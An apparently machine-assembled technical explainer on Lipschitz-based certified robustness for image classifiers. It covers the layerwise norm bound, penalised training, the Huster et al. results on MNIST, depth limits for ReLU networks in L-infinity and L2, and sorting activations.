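# Why deeper Lipschitz-penalised networks are hard to train and gain little certified robustness

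## What is a Lipschitz certificate, and how does a penalty train a network for one?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a classifier's input, deliberately chosen to make the classifier give a different answer. On images, the change can be too faint for a person to notice. A Lipschitz certificate is a proof that no perturbation below a stated size can change the classifier's answer on a particular input. The proof depends on how far the winning class's score is ahead of the others and on the network's Lipschitz constant, which measures how fast the output can change as the input changes. For the same lead, a smaller constant lets the proof rule out larger perturbations.

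For that reason, researchers began to account for the Lipschitz constant when training neural networks. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, did this by adding a penalty to the training loss. The penalty helped a shallow network, but adding layers made training difficult in one norm and helped only slightly in the other.

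### Perturbations, attacks and proofs

The size of a perturbation depends on the norm used to measure it. The L2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest single change. If an attacker brightens every pixel of a 28-by-28 greyscale image by 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, the perturbation has size 0.1 in L-infinity and 2.8 in L2 (0.1 times the square root of 784, the number of pixels). If the attacker brightens only one pixel by 0.1, the size is 0.1 in both norms. Guarantees in the two norms are therefore not directly comparable. A radius of 0.1 covers far more perturbations in L-infinity, where every pixel can change by 0.1 at once, than in L2.

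Attacking a classifier and counting how often it fails measures its robustness only to the attacks used. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) cites Athalye and colleagues, who reported soon after a 2018 conference announced its acceptances that many of the accepted defences gave inadequate protection. Adversarial training, in which the network learns from inputs that an attack has already perturbed, has a similar limitation. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* that the attack only approximates the worst perturbation, so the training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss. A stronger attack may therefore find a perturbation that causes a higher loss.

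Before Lipschitz methods, complete verifiers could already prove robustness. They encode the network and the permitted perturbations as a system of constraints and use a solver to check it. This problem is NP-complete for common networks, so it can require too much computation as the network grows. A Lipschitz certificate needs no solver. Once a bound on the network's Lipschitz constant is known, certifying an input takes one run of the network and a division. The drawback is that this single bound must hold everywhere, including regions of input space far from any real image.

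### From margin to certified radius

A function f is k-Lipschitz, in a chosen norm, if

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ k ‖x − x′‖ for all inputs x and x′.

A network's Lipschitz constant is the smallest k such that moving the input by any distance d moves the output by at most k times d.

With two classes, the network can output a single score whose sign decides the class. If the network is k-Lipschitz and the score at x is a positive number s, then a perturbation smaller than s/k changes the score by less than s, so the score stays positive. This makes s/k a certified radius, a perturbation size below which the predicted class provably stays the same. The guarantee holds however an attacker searches for the perturbation.

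With more classes the network outputs one score per class, and the largest score wins. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes. A perturbation of size ε moves the whole vector of scores by at most kε, and the question is how much of the margin that movement can remove. In L-infinity each score may move by kε independently of the rest. The leading score can drop by kε while a rival rises by kε, so the lead shrinks by up to 2kε. In L2 the scores share one budget, since the squares of their movements must sum to no more than (kε)². The lead shrinks most when the leader and the rival split the budget equally, each moving kε/√2, for a total of √2·kε. Hence

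certified radius = margin / (2k) in L-infinity, and margin / (√2·k) in L2.

*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives the factor for a general Lp norm as 2^(1−1/p), which equals √2 at p = 2 and tends to 2 as p goes to infinity.

Bounding the difference between two scores directly often gives a tighter bound. If the last layer is linear, with a row of weights w_i for each class i, the earlier layers affect the difference between scores i and j only through w_i − w_j. In L2, the Lipschitz constant of this difference is at most the constant of the earlier layers times the length of w_i − w_j. Tsuzuku and colleagues use this version in their experiments. Huster and colleagues write the test as f_i(x) − f_j(x) − k_ij·ε > 0 for every rival class j, where i is the correct class and k_ij is the bound for the pair. The rival with the highest score does not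 always limit the radius, because a lower-scoring rival may have a larger k_ij.

A large margin alone does not prove that a prediction is robust. Brau and colleagues map the margin around one image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. A conventional network, ResNet-56, has a margin of 10.2 at the image, but the margin falls to zero within an L2 distance of about 0.07. A network built to have a small Lipschitz constant has a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image.

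### The layerwise bound

The exact Lipschitz constant of a trained network is hard to compute unless the network is small. Multiplying upper bounds on each layer's constant gives an upper bound for the whole network with little computation.

A linear layer computes Wx + b, where W is the weight matrix and b the bias. The bias cancels when one subtracts two outputs, so only W matters, and the constant of the layer is the operator norm of W, the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018), in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity*, set out the formulas:

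- In L-infinity the operator norm is the largest absolute row sum. If no input coordinate changes by more than ε, then an output coordinate changes by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights in its row, and an attacker reaches that figure by matching the sign of each change to the sign of its weight.
- In L2 it is the largest singular value of W, also known as the spectral norm. The matrix maps a ball of inputs to an ellipsoid, and the largest singular value gives the longest semi-axis of that ellipsoid per unit of the ball's radius.

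The activation function between linear layers is most often ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero: ReLU(a) = max(a, 0). Its Lipschitz constant is 1 because it never increases the difference between two inputs a and b. If both are positive, the difference stays the same. If both are negative, it becomes zero. If a is positive and b is negative, the outputs differ by a, which is less than a − b. ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, so it doesn't increase the L2 or L-infinity norm of the difference between two vectors either.

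The constants multiply under composition. If the first layer turns a distance d into at most k₁d, and the second multiplies any distance by at most k₂, then the two together give at most k₂k₁d. For a ReLU network with n linear layers this yields

k ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖Wₙ‖.

This is the layerwise bound, which Huster and colleagues call the atomic bound. It is always valid, but Gouk and colleagues note that it can exceed the true constant even when every factor is exact. The bound's slack is the ratio of the bound to the true constant, and this slack can compound as layers are added.

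### A worked example

Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden ReLU units, no biases and one output score. W₁ has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and W₂ is the single row (1, −1). Written out, the network is

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

At the input (1, 0.4) the hidden units take the values 1.4 and 0.6, and the score is 0.8.

| | L-infinity | L2 |
|---|---|---|
| Norm of W₁ | 2 | √2 |
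| Norm of W₂ | 2 | √2 |
| Layerwise bound | 4 | 2 |
| Certified radius at score 0.8 | 0.8 / 4 = 0.2 | 0.8 / 2 = 0.4 |
| True distance to the decision boundary | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The last row follows from the formula for f. Both hidden units are active near this input, so the score is 2x₂, and the smallest change that brings it to zero is lowering x₂ by 0.4. The L2 certificate is exact. The L-infinity certificate is half the true distance, because the layerwise bound allows for both hidden units moving by 2ε at once under a perturbation of size ε. This cannot happen, because the first moves by 2ε only if both inputs change in the same direction, and the second only if they change in opposite directions.

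The factors 2 and √2 in the many-class formula are norms of the row (1, −1), which subtracts one class score from another. If we treat the two hidden units of the same network as the scores of two classes, the margin is still 0.8 and the constant of the remaining single layer is 2 or √2, depending on the norm. The formula then gives 0.8/(2·2) = 0.2 and 0.8/(√2·√2) = 0.4, as before.

### How far the proof holds on a computer

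The argument so far assumes exact real numbers, but a computer rounds them. The L2 norm is one weak point because programs approximate the largest singular value by iteration, whereas a row sum takes a single pass over the matrix. The common power method approaches the singular value from below, so stopping early gives too small a constant and therefore too large a radius. Gram iteration, a more recent method, avoids this problem by approaching the value from above.

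Rounding inside the network can also make a certificate false. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for pairs of inputs that refute the certificates of a formally verified certifier. For ordinarily trained networks on three image datasets, Murray found such pairs only at radii of about two millionths or less, and a search at the standard radii found none among the test images. Murray then gave a network for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, very large biases that cancel in exact arithmetic. The certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at an L2 radius of 0.3, and 24 of those certificates were false. In practice, the risk therefore seems to come more from tampered or badly scaled weights than from ordinary training.

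### Penalties and constraints

Ordinary training gives no reason for the layerwise bound to stay small. A Lipschitz penalty supplies one by adding the bound to the quantity that training minimises. Huster and colleagues penalised ‖W₁‖·‖W₂‖ in their two-layer network, and for n layers the penalised loss reads

(average classification loss on the training data) + λ · ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖Wₙ‖,

with every norm taken in L-infinity or every norm in L2, to match the perturbations one wants to exclude. The classification loss is typically cross-entropy, which falls as the score of the correct class rises relative to the others.

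The weight λ controls the trade-off between fitting the labels and keeping the bound low. Halving the weights and bias of the last layer halves both the margin and the bound and leaves every radius unchanged, so shrinking the weights does not by itself improve robustness. The improvement comes from combining the penalty with the classification loss. Larger margins lower the classification loss and a larger bound raises the penalty, so training favours weights that give a larger margin relative to the bound.

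If λ is too large, the network that minimises the penalised loss hardly responds to its input. At the extreme it is a constant function, which has a Lipschitz constant of zero but is useless as a classifier. Huster and colleagues saw the two-layer network move towards this extreme as the penalty increased. Increasing the penalty at first enlarged the certified region. Increasing it further reduced accuracy on unperturbed images, and beyond a point the certified region stopped growing too. The pattern was the same on training and test images, so overfitting is probably not the explanation.

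Other methods put the bound into the loss differently. Yoshida and Miyato (2017) penalised the sum of the spectral norms, although the bound depends on their product. Tsuzuku and colleagues add √2·c·k to the score of every wrong class during training, where k is the current bound and c is the radius the user asks for. The loss on an input is then low only when its margin exceeds what a certificate of radius c requires.

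Unlike a penalty, a Lipschitz constraint sets a limit that training may not exceed. Gouk and colleagues let the optimiser take its usual step, then scale down any weight matrix whose norm exceeds a preset maximum. Other methods build the limit into the layer, for instance by dividing each matrix by its spectral norm before using it, or use an optimiser that keeps the matrices within the permitted set at every step. If the limit is 1 for every layer, the product of the norms is at most 1 at any depth, so the network is 1-Lipschitz.

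A constraint fixes the Lipschitz bound, which is the denominator of the certified radius, before training, so training can only change the margin. With a penalty, training changes both, and the final bound is unknown until training ends. The certificate is still valid if the bound is computed from the final weights. An error arises only if a penalty is used to push each layer's norm towards 1 and the bound is then computed as if every norm were exactly 1.

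### Certified robust accuracy

A certificate shows that a network's answer is stable, but a stable answer can still be wrong. The usual measure for comparing networks is therefore certified robust accuracy (CRA), the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and with a certified radius of at least a stated size ε. Murray calls the same measure verified robust accuracy. At ε = 0, CRA is practically the ordinary test accuracy, often called clean accuracy, and it never rises as ε grows.

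CRA is a lower bound on the share of inputs that are both correctly classified and truly robust. In the worked example, if a positive score is correct for the input (1, 0.4), that input counts towards CRA at an L-infinity radius of 0.1. It does not count at 0.3, even though no perturbation of that size changes the answer. A low CRA can therefore mean that the network is fragile, or that the bound is too loose to show that it is robust.

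## What happened when layers were added under the penalties?

Huster and colleagues ran their experiment on MNIST. Their shallow network was fully connected, meaning each unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer, and had two linear layers with 500 hidden ReLU units between them. They trained it with the L-infinity penalty in one set of runs and the L2 penalty in another, then applied the same method to networks with more layers.

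### The result in each norm

Huster and colleagues found the L-infinity penalty difficult to optimise in the deeper networks. They do not describe the failure further, so it is unclear whether training diverged, stalled or settled on a nearly constant function.

In L2, the deeper networks did train, but they improved only mildly on the shallow one. The paper plots certified accuracy against perturbation size, but its text gives neither the number of layers nor the CRA values. It describes the L2 results as comparing favourably with those of Tsuzuku and colleagues, who used a four-layer convolutional network. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position of an image, which normally suits images better than full connection. The fully connected design is therefore unlikely to be the main reason the L2 certificates stayed small.

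Deep networks failed to train in L-infinity, so that result is little evidence of what a well-trained one could certify. In L2, training did produce working deep networks, so something else must have kept the gain small.

### How large could a certificate be?

Huster and colleagues also asked how much improvement the data allowed. If two images from different classes both had a certified radius greater than half the distance between them, the midpoint would have to belong to both classes. So if the closest two images from different classes in a dataset are c apart, no classifier can guarantee a radius greater than c/2 for every image.

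Their Proposition 1 covers the case of two classes, labelled +1 and −1, where any two images with different labels lie more than c apart. It states that there is a function with a small Lipschitz constant, at most 2/c, whose sign gives the correct label for every image in the dataset and for every point less than c/2 from one of those images.

The proof builds this function directly. It puts a peak of height 1 on each positive image and a trough of depth 1 on each negative image, and lets each return to zero at a constant slope over a distance of c/2. Near a positive image x⁺, for example, the function is

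f(x) = 1 − (2/c) ‖x − x⁺‖ where ‖x − x⁺‖ < c/2.

The function is zero outside all peaks and troughs. A peak and a trough cannot overlap, because their centres are more than c apart. The slope never exceeds 2/c, and the score at a positive image is 1, so dividing the score by the Lipschitz constant gives a certified radius of 1/(2/c) = c/2. With more than two classes, each class can have its own such function, which separates it from all the others.

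To find c for real data, the paper measures how far each image lies from the nearest image of another class. It reports the distance that 95% of the images reach or exceed, and the proposition applies if the other 5% are left out. The radii in this table are half the reported distances.

| Dataset and norm | Distance to nearest other class, for 95% of images | Radius that Proposition 1 allows |
|---|---|---|
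| MNIST, L2 | 4.06 | 2.03 |
| MNIST, L-infinity | 0.980 | 0.490 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 0.392 | 0.196 |

The L-infinity distance on MNIST is large because the digits are almost entirely black and white, so images of two different digits nearly always have at least one pixel that is dark in one and light in the other. An attacker who can change each pixel by 0.5 could turn every image into the same uniform grey, so a radius of 0.490 is close to the largest any classifier could guarantee. On CIFAR-10, 0.196 corresponds to about 50 of the 255 steps in a pixel's brightness.

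Huster and colleagues judged their own certificates considerably weaker than these limits. However, the function in the proof only memorises its dataset. A new image more than c/2 from every stored image scores zero and so gets no class, and they expected such a function to generalise poorly. Still, the proposition shows that a function with a small Lipschitz constant can separate the training images by a wide margin. It leaves open whether a ReLU network can do so with a small layerwise bound, and Huster and colleagues went on to prove a limit on the functions such networks can represent.

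### The case for underfitting

Proposition 1 matters for the diagnosis because it concerns the training images. A network that overfits does well on its training images and poorly on new ones. Here, the training and test certificates tended to be similar, whereas overfitting would have brought the training certificates close to the limit and left the test certificates short of it. Huster and colleagues also found that adding capacity or training for longer did not materially improve the training certificates. They concluded that the networks were underfitting and that certification needed more powerful models.

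Underfitting can arise in two ways. Either no network of the chosen kind with a low layerwise bound fits the data well, or such networks exist but training does not find them. In both cases, one would expect training results to be similar to test results. The authors favoured the first explanation, partly because a tighter bound gave better certificates on MNIST for a network with only two layers. Their trouble with the L-infinity penalty in deeper networks suggests that the second also played a part.

 

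In a later experiment, adding a layer did help a network fit more under a Lipschitz limit, though with a different activation. Cohen, Huster and Cohen (2019), in *Universal Lipschitz Approximation in Bounded Depth Neural Networks*, replaced ReLU with an activation that sorts all the values in a layer. They tried to fit a simple function of two inputs, made up of three planes, without exceeding a Lipschitz constant of 1. Their two-layer networks failed, but a three-layer network trained in the same way succeeded. A two-layer network sorts once and then combines the sorted values with fixed weights, while a third layer lets the network discard some values and sort again. They observed the two-layer failure only in experiments, but they proved that three layers are enough to approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output in L-infinity.

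The 2018 experiment is weak evidence for a general claim about depth. In a short paper, Huster and colleagues tested fully connected networks on one dataset of small greyscale digits. They report no search over initial weights, optimisers or penalty schedules. They also give no spread over repeated runs, so it is hard to tell how much of a mild improvement is noise.

### Two, three and four layers without a Lipschitz penalty

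Later work suggests that such training choices can matter as much as depth. In *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity*, Abduweili and Liu (2024) trained fully connected MNIST networks of two, three and four layers with stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, which adjusts the weights after each small batch of images. Their main runs used no Lipschitz penalty. In separate runs they varied the scale of the initial weights and added weight decay, which penalises large weights and so indirectly restrains the layer norms.

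They measured CRA at an L2 radius of 1. The table gives their results for networks with 128 units in each hidden layer.

| Network | Clean accuracy | CRA | Lipschitz constant (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | 94.2% | 86.4% | 76.0 |
| 3 layers | 95.6% | 80.6% | 89.5 |
| 4 layers | 96.5% | 58.2% | 102.5 |
| 4 layers, initial weights 0.3 times as large | 92.8% | 72.0% | 99.7 |
| 4 layers, initial weights 3 times as large | 97.4% | 0% | 819.6 |
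| 4 layers, strongest weight decay | 94.0% | 84.1% | 40.1 |

Going from two layers to four raised clean accuracy by 2.3 points but lowered CRA by 28 points. Widening the four-layer network's hidden layers from 128 to 512 units made little difference, giving a CRA of 59.3%. The scale of the initial weights mattered far more. Tripling it removed every certificate, and reducing it raised CRA by almost 14 points. The main runs here compare depths at a single initial scale, so their results may partly reflect how well that scale suits each depth.

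Weight decay recovered most of the loss. With it, the four-layer network had about the same clean accuracy as the two-layer network and came within 2.3 points of its CRA. The comparison favours the deeper network, because Abuduweili and Liu report no two-layer network with weight decay. Even so, the two extra layers brought no gain in CRA.

The four-layer network with weight decay also has a much smaller Lipschitz constant than the two-layer network, 40.1 against 76.0, but a lower CRA. One reason may be that weight decay shrinks the margins along with the constant. Another may be that Abduweili and Liu certified the networks with interval bound propagation, which computes, layer by layer, a range containing every value each unit could take under the permitted perturbations. This method ignores how the units' values depend on one another, so the ranges can become wider than necessary at each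 layer. Some of the fall in CRA from two layers to four may therefore come from looser bounds rather than less robust networks.

To explain the effect of depth, the authors derived a formula for the expected Lipschitz constant of a network with random weights. Each additional layer multiplies the constant by αq, where α is the scale of the weights and q is 1/2 for ReLU, so the constant of a ReLU network grows with depth only if α is greater than 2. The four-layer network in the main runs started with α = 1, so the formula does not predict growth from its initial weights. During training, the authors observed that the Lipschitz constant rose, while CRA first rose and then fell. The comparison therefore also depends on when training stops.

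The CRA values look high for networks trained without a robustness objective. When Tsuzuku and colleagues attacked an ordinarily trained four-layer convolutional network on MNIST, the successful perturbations had a median L2 size of 0.97, so perturbations of size 1 or less could change the answer on more than half of the images. The networks differ, and their pixel scaling may too, but the contrast is a reason to rely more on the trend across depths than on the exact percentages.

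### Lipschitz-margin training in deeper networks

Tsuzuku and colleagues included the Lipschitz bound in the loss of deeper networks by raising the wrong classes' scores, a method they called Lipschitz-margin training. It increased the median certified L2 radius of the four-layer MNIST network from 0.012 to 1.02, about half of the 2.03 that Proposition 1 allows for 95% of the images.

Most of this 85-fold increase came from a tighter bound. Dividing the layerwise bound by the steepest gradient found around the images gives an estimate of the slack, which fell from 39.9 under ordinary training to 1.42 under Lipschitz-margin training. Since a search can miss the steepest point, the true slack may be smaller than either figure. Resistance to attacks improved much less. After Lipschitz-margin training, the perturbations that the attack found typically measured roughly 1.75 in L2, compared with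 0.97 before. They were typically 1.72 times the certified radius.

The gain did not carry over to L-infinity. An L2 radius of 1.02 on a 784-pixel image guarantees an L-infinity radius of only 0.036 (1.02 divided by the square root of 784). Tsuzuku and colleagues note that Kolter and Wong had certified more than 94% of images at an L-infinity radius of 0.1 with the same architecture. Kolter and Wong bounded the network's possible outputs around each image instead of using one global constant, which took far more computation. A four-layer ReLU network can therefore have much stronger L-infinity guarantees when the proof doesn't depend on the layerwise bound.

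Tsuzuku and colleagues found that even in L2, strong regularisation at the start could make training unstable, so they began with a small target radius and increased it linearly over the first five epochs (passes through the training data). They also capped the amount added to the scores of the wrong classes at the correct class's lead, and added nothing for images that the network misclassified. Huster and colleagues mention no comparable measures for their L-infinity penalty, and it is unknown whether a gradual start would have helped there.

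For a larger test, Tsuzuku and colleagues trained a 16-layer residual network, in which blocks of layers add their output to their input. They used SVHN, a dataset of digits cropped from photographs of house numbers. The median certified L2 radius exceeded 0.029, and clean accuracy was 96.4%, compared with 98.3% for a network trained with weight decay. This radius is about a thirty-fifth of the one on MNIST, but the two experiments differed in dataset and architecture as well as depth, and the target radius for the SVHN network was only 0.01.

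The residual design also raises a block's bound from k, the combined bound of the layers inside it, to 1 + k. The skip connection preserves the distance between two inputs, and the layers can add at most k times that distance. The block bounds multiply, so the layerwise bound grows with each block even when every k is below 1.

On the same 16-layer network, a penalty on the spectral norms alone did about as well as ordinary weight decay. Under an attack with an L2 budget of 0.5, the two networks classified 20.4% and 21.0% of test images correctly, while Lipschitz-margin training reached 55.1%. Tsuzuku and colleagues attribute the difference to their loss, which rewards larger margins and accounts for batch normalisation, a step that rescales each channel by the spread of its values in the training data. If a penalty shrinks the weights before this step, the spread shrinks too, and dividing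 by it restores the original scale. A penalty that ignores batch normalisation can therefore reduce the weight norms without making the network less sensitive.

When Tsuzuku and colleagues raised the target radius to 0.1 at this depth and replaced some convolutions with a combination of averaging and convolution, the median certified radius rose above 0.08, but clean accuracy fell to 86%.

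## Could a deeper network under a layerwise bound do better even in principle?

Huster and colleagues suspected that their networks underfitted because a ReLU network with a small layerwise bound can compute only a narrow range of functions. They proved such a limit for L-infinity, and it is the same at every depth. Their argument does not apply to L2, where extra layers can bring the bound closer to the true Lipschitz constant, though only slowly.

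### The absolute value function

The function |x| has a true Lipschitz constant of 1, since its slope is −1 to the left of zero and 1 to the right. A ReLU network computes it exactly with two hidden units:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The first weight matrix is the column (1, −1) and the second is the row (1, 1). Their L-infinity norms are 1 and 2, and their L2 norms are both √2, so the layerwise bound is 2 in either norm and the slack is 2. The bound is loose because multiplying the norms allows for both units being active at once, when one of them is always off. If a two-class network has the score |x| − 1, the input x = 3 is 2 away from the decision boundary, but the layerwise bound certifies a radius of only 1.

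Adding layers can also loosen the layerwise bound without changing the function. *Optimal Deep Nonparametric Regression with Uniformly Bounded Lipschitz Constants* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example 1/2 − |x − 1/2| for inputs between 0 and 1. Its true Lipschitz constant is 1, but its layerwise bound in L2 is 2. Applying the function a second time changes nothing, because its outputs lie between 0 and 1/2, where it returns its input. A stack of ten copies therefore computes the same function as one copy, but its layerwise bound is 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

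A single copy computes the same function without that slack. But in L-infinity, the slack of 2 for |x| is unavoidable, as Huster and colleagues proved for ReLU networks of any depth.

### A limit on changes of slope

Their proof follows a network's score along a straight line through input space. Let h(t) be the score at position t, on a line where the fastest-changing input changes by 1 whenever t does (unit speed in L-infinity). Huster and colleagues define the intrinsic variability of the slope h′ as

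I(h′) = V(h′) + |h′(−∞)| + |h′(∞)|.

Here V is the total variation, the sum of the sizes of all changes in slope. The other two terms are the sizes of the slopes at the far ends. A straight line of slope 1 has an intrinsic variability of 2. For |x|, the slope changes once, by 2, and each end adds 1, so its intrinsic variability is 4.

Theorem 1 of the paper states that if a ReLU network with one output has an L-infinity layerwise bound of k, then I(h′) ≤ 2k along every such line. For |x| this means 4 ≤ 2k, so k is at least 2.

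The proof tracks the intrinsic variability from the inputs to the output:

1. Along the line, each input is a straight-line function of t with a slope of size at most 1, so its intrinsic variability is at most 2.
2. A linear layer forms weighted sums. By the triangle inequality, the intrinsic variability of a sum is at most that of its terms, each multiplied by the size of its weight and added up. A linear layer therefore multiplies the largest intrinsic variability by at most its largest absolute row sum, which is its L-infinity norm.
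3. ReLU never increases intrinsic variability. Suppose a function drops below zero with slope −a and comes back up with slope b. Its slope must change by at least a + b in between. ReLU makes the function flat while it is negative, so the slope changes by a on the way in and b on the way out, again a + b. If the function stays negative to the end of the line, ReLU may add a change in slope, but it also removes the slope at that end, and the total does not rise.

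After the last layer, the intrinsic variability is at most twice the product of all the norms. This limit does not depend on the number of layers, so making a network deeper without raising k does not change it.

The limit becomes severe for functions that turn often. A zigzag whose slope alternates between 1 and −1 has a true constant of 1, however many turns it has. Each turn changes the slope by 2 and the two ends add 2, so with n turns the intrinsic variability is 2n + 2 and k must be at least n + 1. With nine turns, the certified radius is therefore at most a tenth of what the true constant would allow. Even approximating the zigzag requires a bound that approaches at least n + 1 as the error shrinks. Huster and colleagues also give the example of sin(x), which has a true constant of 1 but cannot be approximated arbitrarily well along the whole line under any finite layerwise bound.

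The limit also affects the function behind Proposition 1, which has a peak or trough of slope 2/c at every training image. Along a line through the centre of a peak, the function is flat, rises, falls, and is then flat again. The changes in slope add up to 8/c, so a ReLU network computing this function needs an L-infinity bound of at least 4/c, twice the true constant. The certified radius falls from c/2 to at most c/4, and further if the line crosses more peaks and troughs. These figures are for this particular function, and a smoother one might separate the same images with fewer turns.

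### How much can depth save in L-infinity?

Theorem 1 still allows a small benefit from depth. For functions of one input, a short calculation, which Huster and colleagues do not include, gives the size of that benefit.

With one hidden layer, each change of slope needs its own unit, and the layerwise bound cannot be lower than V. Theorem 1 only requires the bound to be at least half of V plus half the sizes of the two end slopes. For example, a function that equals 1 up to x = 0, falls with slope −1 until x = 1, and then stays at 0 has two slope changes of size 1, so one hidden layer needs a bound of 2. Two hidden layers can compute it as ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)), where every weight has size 1, so the bound is 1, the minimum Theorem 1 allows.

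For a piecewise linear function of one input, extra depth can lower the layerwise bound by at most a factor of two. A network with one hidden layer can reach a bound equal to the larger of V and the sum of the absolute values of the end slopes, which is at most twice the minimum that Theorem 1 sets for deeper networks. For the zigzag, one hidden layer reaches 2n, and no depth gets below n + 1.

Depth could matter more when the network has many inputs. Theorem 1 limits the function along each line separately, so a function may satisfy the limit on every line but still be hard to build with one hidden layer.

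### The tent map

The best-known advantage of depth is that a deep network can build a complicated function from few units by applying a simple function repeatedly. The standard example is the tent map, T(x) = 1 − 2|x − 1/2|, which rises from 0 to 1 with slope 2 and then falls back to 0 with slope −2. Composing L copies of T gives a function with 2^L straight pieces, each with slope 2^L or −2^L, so its true Lipschitz constant is 2^L.

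The layerwise bound of this composition is easy to calculate from the weights. As a network,

T(x) = 1 − 2·ReLU(x − 1/2) − 2·ReLU(1/2 − x),

with a first matrix (1, −1), written as a column, and a second matrix (−2, −2), written as a row. The norms multiply to 1 · 4 in L-infinity and √2 · 2√2 in L2, so the bound is 4 in both. Where two copies meet, the row of one and the column of the next merge into a single matrix of norm 4. The bound for L copies is therefore exactly 4^L.

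| Copies of T | True constant | Layerwise bound | Slack | Lowest L-infinity bound with one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 24 |
| 3 | 8 | 64 | 8 | 112 |
| 5 | 32 | 1,024 | 32 | 1,984 |

In L-infinity, no other ReLU network that computes this function could have a layerwise bound below 4^L. The function has 2^L − 1 turns, each changing the slope by 2 · 2^L, and the ends add another 2 · 2^L. Its intrinsic variability is therefore 2 · 4^L, the maximum that Theorem 1 allows for a bound of 4^L.

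Ten copies of T use 20 hidden units, whereas one hidden layer would need at least 1,023, one for each turn. But depth lowers the bound by less than a factor of two, and each added copy doubles the slack.

The layerwise bound also depends on how T is written. Shi and colleagues start from a version with three hidden units that is common in approximation theory. Its L2 layerwise bound is 6√2, about 8.5, so composing three copies gives a bound of about 611 instead of 64. They point out that a standard method for approximating x² with a deep ReLU network adds up such compositions. As the approximation improves, the norm product grows without limit, although the slope of x² never exceeds 2 between 0 and 1. Theorems on how efficiently deep ReLU networks approximate smooth functions therefore do not automatically apply when the layerwise bound must stay small.

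### Does the limit carry over to L2?

Huster and colleagues add that Theorem 1 also limits networks with a given L2 bound, because the spectral norm of a matrix never exceeds its L-infinity norm. That inequality is false in general, since the column (1, 1) has an L-infinity norm of 1 and a spectral norm of √2. *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2019) gives the correct version in an appendix, which is that the spectral norm of a matrix with m rows is at most √m times its L-infinity norm.

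Even if the inequality were true, the conclusion would not follow. Every network with an L-infinity bound of at most k would also have an L2 bound of at most k, so the networks allowed in L2 would include all those allowed in L-infinity and possibly others that Theorem 1 does not cover.

The single unit ReLU((x₁ + x₂)/√2), which has an L2 bound of 1, is a counterexample. Along the line x₁ = x₂ = t, its slope goes from 0 to √2, so its intrinsic variability is 2√2, or about 2.83, which is more than the 2 that Theorem 1 would allow.

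Measuring the speed along the line in L2 repairs the claim for networks with one hidden layer, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and |x| still needs a bound of 2. The repaired claim fails with more layers, as the following construction shows. It appears in neither paper and approximates |x| with an L2 layerwise bound of 1.

In a network with two units per hidden layer, each layer's values can be treated as a point in the plane. The first layer places positive and negative inputs on opposite rays from the origin, 180 degrees apart. To compute |x|, the network has to turn the negative ray onto the positive one. Each layer rotates the plane so that the negative ray has a small negative component along one axis, while the positive ray does not. ReLU then sets that component to zero, which turns the negative ray by a small angle θ and multiplies its length by cos θ. The positive ray keeps its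 length. A bias keeps the other unit active, and the next layer subtracts that bias.

A rotation has a spectral norm of 1, so the layerwise bound stays at 1 however many layers there are. If the negative ray turns 180 degrees in N equal steps, the finished network computes

f(x) = x for x ≥ 0, and f(x) = cosᴺ(180°/N) · |x| for x < 0,

on any bounded range of inputs. It needs N − 1 hidden layers, because the output layer can carry out the last step.

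| Hidden layers | Slope to the left of zero | Total change of slope at zero |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.25 | 1.25 |
| 9 | −0.61 | 1.61 |
| 99 | −0.95 | 1.95 |
| Limit | −1 | 2 |

With one hidden layer and the same L2 bound, the slope can change by at most 1 in total, as in the function |x|/2. Depth therefore reduces the slack in L2, and enough layers almost remove it for |x|. However, the shortfall with N layers is roughly 5/N, so getting within 5% takes about a hundred layers. The same rotations do not help in L-infinity, where a rotation can have a norm of up to √2.

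No finite number of layers can compute |x| exactly. Anil and colleagues prove this as part of a more general result. If every weight matrix in a single-output ReLU network has a spectral norm of at most 1, and the gradient of its output with respect to its input has an L2 norm of 1 almost everywhere, then the network computes a linear function plus a constant.

Their proof works backwards from the output. The gradient is a product of one factor per layer, each with norm at most 1, so the gradient can have norm 1 only if every factor does. In the last layer, switching off a hidden unit with a non-zero weight would reduce the norm, so every unit that affects the output must stay on almost everywhere. ReLU does not change the value of a unit that stays on, so the last two linear layers collapse into one, and the same argument applies to the layer before. The theorem rules out only exact computation.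 In the construction above, the gradient norm is slightly below 1 for negative inputs. In training, the same loss of gradient norm can accumulate from layer to layer.

### Sorting instead of ReLU

Anil and colleagues propose replacing ReLU with GroupSort, an activation that divides a layer's values into groups and sorts each group in ascending order. With groups of two, it turns a pair (a, b) into (min(a, b), max(a, b)). This version is called MinMax, or MaxMin in their paper. When one group covers the whole layer, the activation is called FullSort.

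Sorting changes only the order of the values, so it preserves every Lp norm of the backpropagated gradient. ReLU, by contrast, discards the gradient at inactive units.

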